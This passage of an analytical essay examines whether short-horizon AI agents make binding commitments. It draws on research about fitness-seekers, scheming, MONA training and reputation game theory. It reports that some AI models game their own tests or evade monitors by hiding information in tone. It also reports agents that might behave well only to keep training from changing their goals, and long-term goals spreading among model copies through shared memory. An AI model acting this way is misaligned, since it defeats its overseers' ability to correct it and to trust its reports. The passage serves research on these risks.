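| Tewolde and colleagues | the terms, the vote, and whether to accept | the stages of proposing and voting, enforcement |
| *GT-HarmBench* | how to respond | the commitment itself |

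The agents in the first four experiments chose to bind themselves, but none had to invent a way to do so. The first two experiments trained their agents on the games, while the language models were already trained. None of these experiments trained a language model on short episodes and then checked whether it had started looking for ways to bind itself.

Agents may put off committing for as long as they can if designers don't give them a commitment device. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025) studied agents that share a chore with a deadline in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*. Working is a burden, but everyone loses if the chore isn't finished. They proved that an agent willing to do the whole job will wait until the last moment in case another agent helps. If the job takes three steps and there are ten, the agent does nothing for the first seven. An agent that could visibly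 break its own tools at the start might force the others to do the work, but the game doesn't allow this.

### What an agent would pay depends on what training made it want

Agents can do well in training for different reasons. Mallen, of Redwood Research, calls AIs "fitness-seekers" if they want to do well by the standards of the process that selects them, or want something very close to that. They might want reward on the episode, the return on a single action, or influence in deployment, which means being the model that developers put to use. Whether a fitness-seeker would pay for the price lock depends on which of these it wants.

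| What the agent wants | The lock wins 1 later in the episode | The lock wins 1 in the next episode | The lock wins nothing, but developers prefer models that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | up to 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Return on the action | up to 1 without discounting | nothing | nothing |
| Influence in deployment | as much as helps its selection | as much as helps its selection | any reward it can give up and still be chosen |

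An agent that wants reward on the episode cares about every action that shares its reward. Mallen points out that these actions needn't make up exactly one conversation. If developers reward a model separately for checking its own work, the checking is a different episode from the work. The model doing the work would then sacrifice nothing for a commitment that only helped the checking. If many conversations share one reward, the model might accept a loss to make a commitment in the first that wins a concession in the last.

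When there is one reward at the end, as is usual for language models, an agent that wants the return on its current action behaves the same as one with the other motive, so training can't favour either. The two motives lead to different behaviour when actions are scored separately. Under MONA, an agent that cares only about its current action would give up reward for a lock only up to the value of the overseer's approval. With ordinary discounting at a factor of 0.5, it would give up as much as 0.5 now for a gain of 1 at the next step. But it wouldn't want to control its later actions, because it would still weigh the remaining rewards in the same proportions when choosing them.

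An action might want to control later ones if several actions together could seize the reward system. Whichever action ended up in control could keep the benefits for itself, just as Parfit's hitchhiker can refuse to pay once he is in town, so the earlier actions would want a way to bind it to share. Mallen doubts that this problem would hold back such a plot for long. Sharing would take so little that even slight regard for the other actions might be enough to motivate it.

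An agent that wants influence in deployment is the most likely to make commitments whose benefits come after the episode. Mallen's test for distinguishing it from a pure reward-seeker is to credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts even if its developers will retrain it afterwards, while an influence-seeker refuses in order to keep its influence. By the same logic, an influence-seeker might give up reward to accept a permanent record of everything it does, if developers favoured models that accepted one. It would also avoid a profitable price lock if that alarmed developers. Its horizon usually extends to the next selection decision or the end of its deployment. Mallen regards caring about influence decades away as more typical of a schemer.

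Training may also produce none of these motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for simpler patterns triggered by particular situations, such as grabbing a piece of rubbish whenever one is in view. A model could similarly learn to lock its price whenever a buyer hesitates, without considering when the lock will make money. If it learned this habit in ten-minute negotiations, it might keep doing so in year-long ones, whatever its horizon.

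## Does a short horizon survive long tasks and long deployments?

An agent can be good at long tasks without caring about the distant future, because its horizon determines which rewards it counts, not how long a task it has the skill to finish. A builder who is about to emigrate may do an excellent three-week roof repair without caring whether the roof leaks in five years.

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR calls it a "time horizon", which is easily confused with the short horizon of a short-sighted agent. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, a 2025 model, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks,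 which mostly involve software, couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

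METR warns that a time horizon isn't the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working five times faster would take just over three hours on a task that takes a person 16, so it could still finish the task even if it cared about nothing after this evening. METR also treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A year-long deployment may similarly be a series of short jobs.

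The figures are also approximate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

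Skill at long tasks may still affect an agent's horizon indirectly, through how developers produce that skill and how people then use the agent.

### Longer episodes and rewards for outcomes

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, the philosopher Carlsmith considers an AI trained on month-long episodes. Training would penalise it for ignoring anything that affects its reward within the month. Such training could therefore encourage a price lock that wins a concession three weeks later, which training on five-minute episodes would discourage.

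But a month is still very different from a trillion years, as Carlsmith points out. The AI's reward can't depend on anything that happens after the episode, so training puts no direct pressure on it to care about what happens then. Training also discourages the AI from giving up reward within the episode for something later, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year. The exception is an AI that pursues reward in training as a means to a later goal, since it gives up no reward while training lasts.

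Carlsmith nevertheless thinks longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. An AI trained on long episodes is used to thinking about distant consequences and good at predicting them, so less would have to change for it to start caring about them. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that an AI trained to care about the next year would more readily extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to care about the next five minutes, though he can't justify it. Dropping the time limit might make a goal simpler, but that applies to both AIs, and he doubts that "five minutes" is a much simpler limit than "a month".

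Rewarding only the final outcome makes an agent patient up to the end of the episode, because early sacrifices get full credit for late success. But developers can only reward outcomes they can check in time. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and maths but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's new tests included some work of this kind, such as designing new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful. Outcome rewards therefore probably lengthen horizons only as far as developers can wait for results.

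### When users want results next year

Users often want results that take longer than any practical episode. Carlsmith's example is a company that wants an AI to maximise its profit over the next year. The developers could let the AI act, wait a year and reward it according to the profit, but they would have to repeat this many times, which would take too long.

Developers could instead reward the AI today according to an assessor's judgement of whether its behaviour will lead to profit. The AI might then come to care about next year's profit, in which case the developers would have deliberately given it a goal beyond the episode. Or it might just learn to please the assessor. The two motives produce the same behaviour until the assessor makes a mistake. For example, if a ten-year supply contract looks good to the assessor but will lose money, an AI that wants approval will sign it, while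 one that wants profit won't.

Carlsmith also worries that developers would have little control over which long-term goal they produced. An assessor might be able to tell that a plan will make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. Rewarding the AI based on that early judgement therefore doesn't distinguish an AI that wants honest success from one that wants success by any means, whereas a reward given after the three years could take the harm into account.

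Developers could also build an agent from a program that keeps a plan and calls a language model for each step. Carlsmith thinks such systems may be the best way to pursue long-term goals, and nobody needs to train the whole system on whether it achieves them. One call to the model could add "sign an exclusive contract" to the plan, and a later call could sign the contract just because it was the next step. A rival would then face a system that makes long-term commitments, even if the model inside it never considers anything beyond its current step.

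### How big the agent thinks its episode is

An agent that wants reward on the current episode may start acting on a longer horizon even if what it wants doesn't change. Redwood Research points out that its behaviour depends on how long it thinks the episode is. If it expects its reward as soon as it finishes one small job, little beyond that job matters to it, but if it regards its entire deployment as one episode, it also cares about rewards many months away.

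Suppose an agent trained in ten-minute negotiations is deployed for a year. Locking its price reduces its reward by 0.5 now but leads a buyer to give in next month, which adds 1. The agent gains from the lock if the whole year is one episode, but not if each conversation is a separate episode. If it is unsure, it should lock its price when it thinks the chance of a year-long episode is above one half. If the buyer's concession adds 10 instead, a chance above 5% is enough. So a short-sighted agent with slight doubts about where its episode ends could bind itself for a large and distant gain.

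Redwood Research suggests giving such agents smaller jobs. A company could ask each of many agents to improve one part of the training process on a small budget, instead of asking one agent to advance the frontier of AI. But agents concerned only with their own jobs cooperate less well, much like departments in a large bureaucracy.

The agent may also be unsure what counts as reward once training is over. It might carry on as if it were still in training, in case it is, or fall back on its other motives. Or it might reconsider what it wants, with results that Redwood Research considers highly unpredictable. Reconsidering its goals is one way an agent with short-term goals could acquire a long-term one during deployment.

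### Memory, and goals that spread

Many copies of a model may work at once, and a long-term goal could spread among them even if only one copy acquires it at first. Redwood Research thinks a copy could acquire such a goal by accident, or because somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task. That copy would then have a reason to recruit others to help it reach the goal, and it could do so by leaving messages in memory files, chat channels or shared code. A copy that cares only about its current reward has no such reason to spread its outlook, so long-term goals are more likely to spread.

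Even if a long-term goal rarely appears in any one session, it is likely to appear somewhere in a large enough deployment. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per session and sessions are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 sessions is about 63%. The goal would still have to spread, and other copies might ignore messages from the copy that has it. Redwood Research itself thinks that a copy seeking its own reward would report another copy if reporting earned it more reward.

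There is little evidence that goals spread this way. Redwood Research cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X, which suggests that a persona can spread between copies through shared material. But a persona is much easier to pick up than a long-term plan, and the account of how goals might spread is speculative.

Memory can also help an agent work over long periods, and researchers have tested this with simulated businesses. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, put language models in charge of a vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs, a failure of what they call long-term coherence. This result is little evidence about agents' horizons, because an agent that wants next month's profit can still forget to restock the machine.

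*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model managed 20 machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It chose products and prices, ordered stock that took three days to arrive, and paid 35 yuan for each day's visit to a machine. It also had a notebook that stayed intact when the software condensed its earlier conversation. Its score was its cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock on the last day.

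An agent that counted only the present day and the next two would have no reason to order stock, because it couldn't sell the goods until the day after that. A model that orders stock is therefore behaving as if its horizon were at least four days. But its instructions specified what to maximise, so it may just have been following them. Four of the five models also did worse than a program that followed fixed stock-management rules. That program had no concern for the future, so high long-run profit isn't evidence of a long horizon either.

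A better test would offer the agent something that pays after the last day. Suppose that on day 170 it could spend 1,000 yuan on a contract that brings in 5,000 on day 190. An agent that cared only about its score would decline, while one that had come to care about the business might accept. But an agent might also accept just because good managers in its training data sign such contracts.

The notebook is also a poor commitment device. A model could write "never sell below cost" on day 1, but it can overwrite the note on day 50. An earlier session can influence a later one through memory, but it can't bind the later session without something that session can't erase.

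### When developers remove the agents they catch

Short-sighted agents that cheat are relatively easy to catch. According to Redwood Research, this is because the current episode is their only chance to get what they want, and they often don't care what happens when somebody finds out. Developers who keep removing the cheating agents they notice may therefore be left with more patient agents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 candidate models cheat for immediate reward and 10 hide long-term goals. If an inspection removes 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, 18 short-sighted models and 9 far-sighted ones remain. The far-sighted share has risen from a tenth to a third, although no model has changed its goals. This effect depends on some of the original models being far-sighted. Developers could also respond by fixing the rewards that made cheating worthwhile, which wouldn't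 favour far-sighted models in the same way.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Open Problems with Myopia*, has argued that training could favour patience even if nobody inspects the models. Suppose a selling agent wants to sell only its own brand, while its developers reward it for all sales. If it cares only about the current episode, it pushes its own brand and loses reward. If it also cares about later episodes, it may sell everything for now so that the developers don't train its preference away, and so earn more reward. Training could therefore lengthen the agent's horizon instead of correcting its goal, which is the exception Carlsmith allows for. But training might just teach the agent to want all sales, depending on which change is easier to make.

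Hubinger's argument requires a model that thinks about how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a model that sometimes does this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They read transcripts of GLM-5.3 from standard tests as part of their work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. The tests didn't mention training or future models.

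A model that behaves well today so that its successor will have good habits is trying to use training to bind that successor, much as an agent might commit itself against its own later choices. Højmark and Newman think GLM-5.3 was protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but they warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

It is less clear that GLM-5.3 cares about anything beyond the episode. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that its reasoning came from reward-seeking during training and elaborate speculation about how it was being tested. A model that has learned to look for what its graders might want could write thoughtful remarks about future models to score well in the current episode. The transcripts also come from the finished model, and Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for this reasoning during training.

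### How MONA keeps training short-sighted

MONA, Google DeepMind's method of short-sighted training with far-sighted approval, targets reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. Farquhar and colleagues are mainly concerned with hacks that take several steps, such as setting an easy test and then passing it, because an overseer may not notice anything wrong with any single step.

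Ordinary training strengthens an action according to its return, which includes later rewards in the episode. For an action at step i, MONA replaces the return with

rᵢ + aᵢ

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. Later rewards don't enter the sum, so the action gets no credit for what it goes on to cause. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements or a handwritten rule, and can spend as long as necessary on each estimate. But it has to judge the action without seeing its results.

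Farquhar and colleagues proved that under MONA an agent has an incentive to control only its present situation and the two rewards for its present action. Under ordinary training, it also has an incentive to control every later situation and reward in the episode. A MONA agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now, but it gains nothing by setting up a later deception.

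The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In one environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even if they weren't thorough, and then for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, held-back tests. The model trained with MONA had lower measured reward but wrote better code.

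In another experiment, the same model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone and use the tone to decide. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model was unaffected, and scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.

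The monitor had less effect than one might expect. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then put both boxes in the hole. The MONA agent put in one box and stopped. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval. Longer horizons made the hack more likely, but when the approval was very inaccurate, an agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the intended task. Even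 then, some horizons let the agent do the task without learning the hack.

The benefit disappears if the approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan task, the approval for each rewritten application depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy.

MONA also gives up strategies that work but that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught it. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that just prints the answers the tests expect. Its designers didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought the risks were still too small to justify the loss of performance.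 The language-model experiments had only two steps per episode, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for months.

### The overseer's horizon replaces the agent's

An agent trained with MONA can learn to make commitments that it would never value itself. For example, the seller's lock brings a loss of 0.5 now, a gain of 1 at the next step and an expected loss of 3 five steps from now. Left to itself, an agent that counts only the present step would decline the lock.

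| Overseer's horizon | Immediate reward | Approval | Total | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | discourages the lock |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | encourages the lock |
| 10 | −0.5 | 1 − 3 = −2 | −2.5 | discourages the lock |

The totals are the same as for an agent with the overseer's horizon and no overseer. So a rival who knows that the agent is short-sighted can't conclude that it won't bind itself. The rival would also need to know how far ahead the overseer looked and whether the overseer understood what the lock was for. This helps developers, because an overseer who sees that a commitment is dangerous can train the agent not to make it, even if it would have been worthwhile within the episode.

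The agent's behaviour after training depends on what it learned to want. If it acquired the habit of locking prices, the habit may continue without an overseer. If it wants reward for its present action, it needs continued approval or some other reward. Redwood Research suggests that developers could train the second kind of agent with MONA and then tell it that approval is zero in deployment, so that every action counts towards a single reward at the end of the job. The agent would then work as well as one trained to want reward on the episode. But it would also value any commitment that brought a benefit before the job ended, so it would lose much of its short horizon in deployment.

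### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo questioned this whole approach in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). One of his objections is that if the feedback depends on long-term consequences, the agent has to consider them too. An overseer who scores a price lock has to estimate how buyers will react over the coming year. The agent's best way to earn a high score may be to make its own estimate and pick the action that comes out best. It would then choose actions for their effects long after the episode, even though it was trained to maximize its score for only one step at a time.

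Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA agents will plan ahead, which is why they include the approval. They reply that a plan the overseer can't follow earns no extra approval, so the agent has no reason to learn it. This is a good answer to worries about secret schemes, but it is less reassuring about commitment, because a binding threat can be easy to understand. An overseer who wants the company to win its negotiations may approve of one.

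Ngo also warned that an agent might learn to pursue its own aims within its reasoning, whatever the training method rewards. Farquhar and colleagues concede this. MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't attempt them. For example, a model whose developers gave it a strong character may act on that character in ways that MONA training never encouraged.

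The disagreement is about whether the agent ends up wanting the overseer's approval or the results that the overseer is trying to predict. Suppose a lock costs 3 and will return 10 next year, but the overseer expects it to return only 1. An agent that wants approval would get a total of −2 for buying the lock, so it declines. An agent that wants next year's profit expects a net gain of 7, so it buys. MONA would discourage the second agent each time it bought such a lock in training. If training never included a lock that the overseer misjudged, both agents would act the same way in training, and the difference would appear only in deployment.

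## What can a patient, committed rival extract from a short-sighted agent?

An agent that counts only the present round may still meet the same rival thousands of times. Economists model this as a game between a patient player, who gives all later rounds heavy weight, and a short-run player, who counts only the present one. In *Reputation*, Manea (2016) allows the short-run side to be either one very impatient player or a series of newcomers who each play once. An AI model that starts afresh in every conversation but can read a log of earlier ones would also fit the short-run role.

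*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves the central result. In its model, one patient player meets a sequence of opponents who each play once and have seen all previous play. Before the first round, the opponents think there is a small chance that the patient player is a committed type, which makes the same move in every round whatever happens. That move is the one the patient player would most like to bind itself to, such as going straight in Chicken.

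The patient player may just be maximising its own payoff, imitating the committed type only while that is worthwhile. Levine and Fudenberg proved that its average payoff in any Nash equilibrium has a lower bound, which approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the player's discount factor approaches 1.

### At most six crashes

Suppose a patient driver A plays Chicken against a new driver B in each round. As before, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. B does better by swerving whenever it thinks A is more than 50% likely to go straight.

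Suppose B drivers start with a 1% belief that A is the committed type, who always goes straight, and A goes straight every round. A crash can happen only if that round's B thought A was at most 50% likely to go straight. By Bayes' rule, the next driver divides the old probability that A is committed by the probability that A would go straight. Each crash therefore at least doubles the probability that A is committed, from 1% to at least 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and then 64%. Rounds in which B swerves never lower it. Once it reaches 64%, A is more than 50% likely to go straight even if every other type would swerve, so every later driver swerves. A crashes at most six times, however long the game lasts.

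In general, followers can fail to give way in at most log μ / log q rounds, where μ is the prior and q is the belief above which they give way (Wolitzky, 2024, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*). Here the ratio is 6.6, so the limit is six rounds.

The worst case for A is that all the crashes come first, when they matter most. A gets 0 in each of the first six rounds and 4 in every later round. A's discounted average payoff is therefore 4δ⁶, where δ is its discount factor. The table gives the same calculation for other priors.

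| Prior chance that A is committed | Most crashes | A's minimum at δ = 0.99 | At δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3.88 | 2.92 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 6 | 3.77 | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| one in a million | 19 | 3.30 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

A can get at least 1 per round by always swerving, so a guarantee below 1 adds nothing. If the other player initially sees a 1% chance that A is committed to never swerving, A needs a discount factor of about 0.8 for its reputation to guarantee more than 1. The same reputation gets A nearly the whole Stackelberg payoff if A is patient, but almost no gain if A is impatient.

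Patience here is measured per encounter, so an ordinary company that deals with an agent often is very patient. If the company discounts money by 10% a year and makes 1,000 deals a year, its discount factor is about 0.9999 per deal, and its guarantee in this game would be almost exactly 4.

There can be at most six crashes, and there will be none if B expects even an ordinary A to go straight to protect its reputation, because B then swerves from the first round. A only needs B to expect that A will go straight again. As Wolitzky points out, a long run of the same move convinces followers that they will see it again, even if it doesn't convince them that the player is committed.

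Making the crash worse for B helps A. If B got −100 from a crash instead of 0, B would swerve whenever it thought A was more than about 0.98% likely to go straight, so the 1% prior would be enough by itself.

Patience guarantees A much less without any such doubt. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) works out which average payoffs are possible when everyone knows the patient player is an ordinary maximiser. In Chicken, a sufficiently patient A could average anything from 1 to 4, with the low of 1 occurring when every B expects A to yield. A 1% doubt raises the bottom of that range to 3.77 when δ is 0.99.

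The results of earlier reputation models, including Kreps and Wilson's answer to the chain-store paradox, depended on which unusual type the modeller added. For example, the outcome doesn't change if competitors suspect only that the chain might always share its markets. Levine and Fudenberg's bound holds as long as the followers think the right type is possible, whatever other types they also consider.

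Unclear signals also weaken this result less than they weaken a single act of commitment. A follower may dismiss one doubtful glimpse of a missing steering wheel, as Bagwell argued, but a long series is harder to dismiss. Wolitzky explains a 1992 extension in which followers see the patient player's moves only through noise. With high probability, they still expect something very different from committed play in only a limited number of rounds.

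### Commitments that help the follower

B gets 1 for yielding in Chicken, which is less than the 2 it would average if both drivers chose by coin toss. But the theorem applies equally to commitments that followers welcome. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, uses a game between a seller and a buyer, with the seller's payoff first:

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer doesn't trust |
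|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Low quality | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The seller gets 1 more from low quality than from high quality, whatever the buyer does. In a single deal, the buyer expects low quality and doesn't trust the seller, so both get 0. If the seller could commit to high quality, the buyer would trust the seller, and the seller would get 2 and the buyer 1.

Buyers trust the seller when they think the probability of high quality is above one half, so the doubling argument works as it did in Chicken. From a prior of 1%, at most six buyers refuse, and the seller loses 1 on each. Manea's version of the bound weights the Stackelberg payoff by δ⁶ and the worst payoff from the committed move by 1 − δ⁶. Here the bound is 3δ⁶ − 1, which is 1.82 when the discount factor δ is 0.99 and 0.59 when it is 0.9.

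*Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) mentions governments that benefit from committing to low taxes, so that citizens invest, and central banks that benefit from committing to low inflation. Short-sighted citizens could also benefit from either commitment.

However, the theorem guarantees only the patient player's payoff. Li and Pei show that a patient seller can make the committed move much less often and still earn as much as if it always made it. With the payoffs above, their formula allows high quality as little as 40% of the time. In that case, buyers trust the seller in four fifths of the rounds and get high quality in half of those rounds. In the remaining fifth, they don't trust it and quality is low. The seller averages 2.5 in the trusting rounds and 2 overall, the same as an honest seller. The buyers average 0, the same as if they never bought anything.

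### When followers can't see the whole record

Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs changing when the players don't move at the same time, because followers may then be unable to tell one strategy from another. For example, a restaurant with no customers can't show that it cooks well. Followers may also lack access to the record of earlier rounds, and a patient rival can't build a reputation for bullying or for honesty with an agent that sees none of that record.

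Partial records can be nearly as bad for the seller. In Pei's model, each buyer sees what all earlier buyers did but only a limited number of the seller's choices. In one possible outcome, buyers start out distrusting the seller. The next buyer always refuses after low quality and has only a small chance of trusting the seller after high quality. Once one buyer trusts the seller, the others follow.

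That small chance keeps the seller trying, and a more patient seller will keep trying for an even smaller chance. Roughly, the seller loses 1 by offering quality that nobody trusts, and hopes to gain 2 per round forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, this gain is worth about 20 in total, so a 5% chance of getting it is enough. At 0.99, it is worth about 200, so a 0.5% chance is enough. The more patient seller can therefore wait about ten times as long for trust, and in both cases the wait uses up the whole benefit of the reputation.

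Pei suggests something like this explains why buyers in some developing countries keep expecting low-quality malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder. His remedy is a signal that can occur only when quality is high, such as an unforgeable certificate on a small fraction of products. Telling buyers only which products were bad doesn't work.

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) finds that reputations also form slowly when patient players can erase their records. Players with short records have worse reputations when players expect to stay in the game longer, presumably because they may have erased part of a long, bad record.

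Pei (2023) proved in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* that a patient seller can secure its committed payoff even when buyers have short memories, if providing quality is less of a burden when the buyer trusts the seller. Buyers in the model see how often the seller chose each level of quality in its last K deals, but not in what order, and they don't know how long the seller has been in business. The result holds even when K is 1.

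The proof shows that such a seller never finds it worthwhile to spoil a clean record and later restore it, so it cheats at most once while its record is clean. A buyer who sees a clean record can therefore be fairly confident that the seller won't cheat this time, even if the record covers only one deal.

Longer memories can make buyers worse off. Suppose buyers trust the seller only if high quality is at least 80% likely. A buyer who sees one bad deal among the last ten, without knowing when it happened, may put the chance that the current deal is bad at 10% and still trust the seller. The seller can then cheat once every ten deals indefinitely. If buyers see only the last four deals, one bad deal suggests a 25% chance, so they refuse and cheating isn't worthwhile. In Pei's model, buyers can count on nearly their best outcome only when K, the number of past deals they see, is below a cutoff,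 which is five in this example. His results require a committed move that is always a sacrifice, so they don't cover Chicken, where going straight is A's best reply to a driver who swerves.

### Which reputations wear out

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved that when followers see only noisy evidence of what a patient player did, such as whether a product broke, that player cannot permanently keep a reputation for a move it would rather not make if there were only one round.

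When a seller has delivered good results for years, customers put one failure down to bad luck. The seller can therefore cut corners occasionally, with almost no harm to its reputation each time, but the failures add up until customers learn what kind of seller it is.

In the simplest equilibria, where customers respond only to the seller's current reputation, the seller can't avoid this by resolving never to cut corners. If customers were certain that even an ordinary seller would always make the effort, they could learn nothing from good or bad results about which type they faced. A bad result would then have no consequences, so the seller would have no reason to make the effort.

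A reputation can fade without contradicting Levine and Fudenberg's bound, because the bound concerns a player's average payoff as calculated at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 rounds carry 95% of the weight in that average. The reputation may also last if followers see every move clearly, since a single lapse would then reveal the player's type. Wolitzky describes another way to preserve it, which is a constant small chance that a new type has replaced the old one. For example, customers would remain uncertain about a company that might change its owners or software at any time.

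A's reputation for going straight needn't wear out as the quality seller's does. The seller gives something up by providing quality, but once B swerves, A gets 4 for going straight and only 3 for swerving. A can therefore keep bullying B indefinitely, which is bad for short-sighted followers. Some hostile reputations do wear out, though. A firm that deters competitors by keeping its prices lower than it would like is tempted to raise them, just as the seller is tempted to lower quality.

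### Would a longer horizon protect the follower?

If B is patient too, seeing A go straight a hundred times may not persuade B to yield. B may suspect that A will do something worse once B yields. Wolitzky explains that A can prove what it does while B holds out, but not what it would do if B yielded. B may also be holding out to build its own reputation.

Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, calls reputation effects "elusive" between comparably patient players, and shows that the ability to offer binding contracts doesn't necessarily change this. In his main example, a player who acts tough may be mistaken for a softer type that makes the same demands but tends to give in after a while. The rival waits for that, and can wait so long that acting tough isn't worthwhile.

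So patience can protect B, but in Chicken B would need a lot of it. Wolitzky's lecture describes an exception, found by the economist Klaus Schmidt, for commitments that already leave the other player with the least it can guarantee itself. Going straight is such a commitment, because B can guarantee itself 1 by swerving and can get no more than that against a driver who goes straight. B therefore has nothing worse to fear after yielding, and if A is much more patient than B, A can still secure nearly 4. An agent whose horizon grew from one encounter to ten might be no safer from a rival that plans for thousands.

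### Which threats move a short-sighted agent

A short horizon protects an agent from threats to punish it later. Suppose a rival demands 1 from an agent now and threatens to inflict a loss of 5 if the agent refuses.

| Agent | Loss comes in the same step | Two steps later | Ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 1 | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Horizon of 3 | pays | pays | refuses |
| Discount factor of 0.5, no cut-off | pays | pays | refuses |

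The rival can move the discounting agent by threatening a large enough distant loss. If the loss is ten steps away, anything above 1,024 would be enough. No loss is large enough to move an agent that gives the tenth step no weight.

If a short-sighted agent always looks the same distance ahead, a rival threatening a punishment beyond that horizon can wait until the punishment falls within it and then repeat the demand. This won't work on an agent whose fixed lifetime ends before the punishment.

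Threats that take effect immediately work on all these agents. A short-sighted agent also has no reputational reason to resist them. Suppose the rival demands 1 in every round, and a single refusal would lose the agent 5 but end the demands for good. An agent with a constant horizon of 4 compares a loss of 4 from giving in with a loss of 5 from refusing, so it gives in. It makes the same choice in every later round, and after 100 rounds it has lost 100 to avoid losing 5. An agent with a horizon of 6 would have refused at the start.

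The agent has to believe the threat, and carrying it out may well hurt the rival too. But a patient rival can accept the harm of carrying out a few threats for the sake of later payments, just as A can accept six crashes.

The agent's owner could end the payments by forbidding the agent to make them, a precommitment the agent has no reason to make for itself. If the rival knows about the ban, it gains nothing by threatening, because its advantage depends on the agent choosing whatever is best for itself in the current round. An updateless agent might refuse to pay even without a ban, if the rival could predict its policy before deciding whether to threaten it.

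Short-sighted agents are also bad at retaliating. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which one of the opponent's moves would leave the patient player with a payoff of −2. The move also hurts the opponent in the same round, so a short-run opponent never makes it, and the patient player can always get at least 0. A patient opponent could threaten to make it. So a rival risks less by bullying a short-sighted agent than by bullying one that has a reason to punish it to deter future bullying.

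### What the patient side loses

An agent that ignores distant punishments also ignores distant rewards, which makes it a poor partner. Two patient players can keep cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3.

Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this fails when one side is short-run and the players move simultaneously. The short-run player defects in every round, so the patient player does too, and both get 1. The result is the same if the short-run player moves second, because it would defect even after seeing the patient player cooperate. Here the patient player would do better with a partner that looked further ahead.

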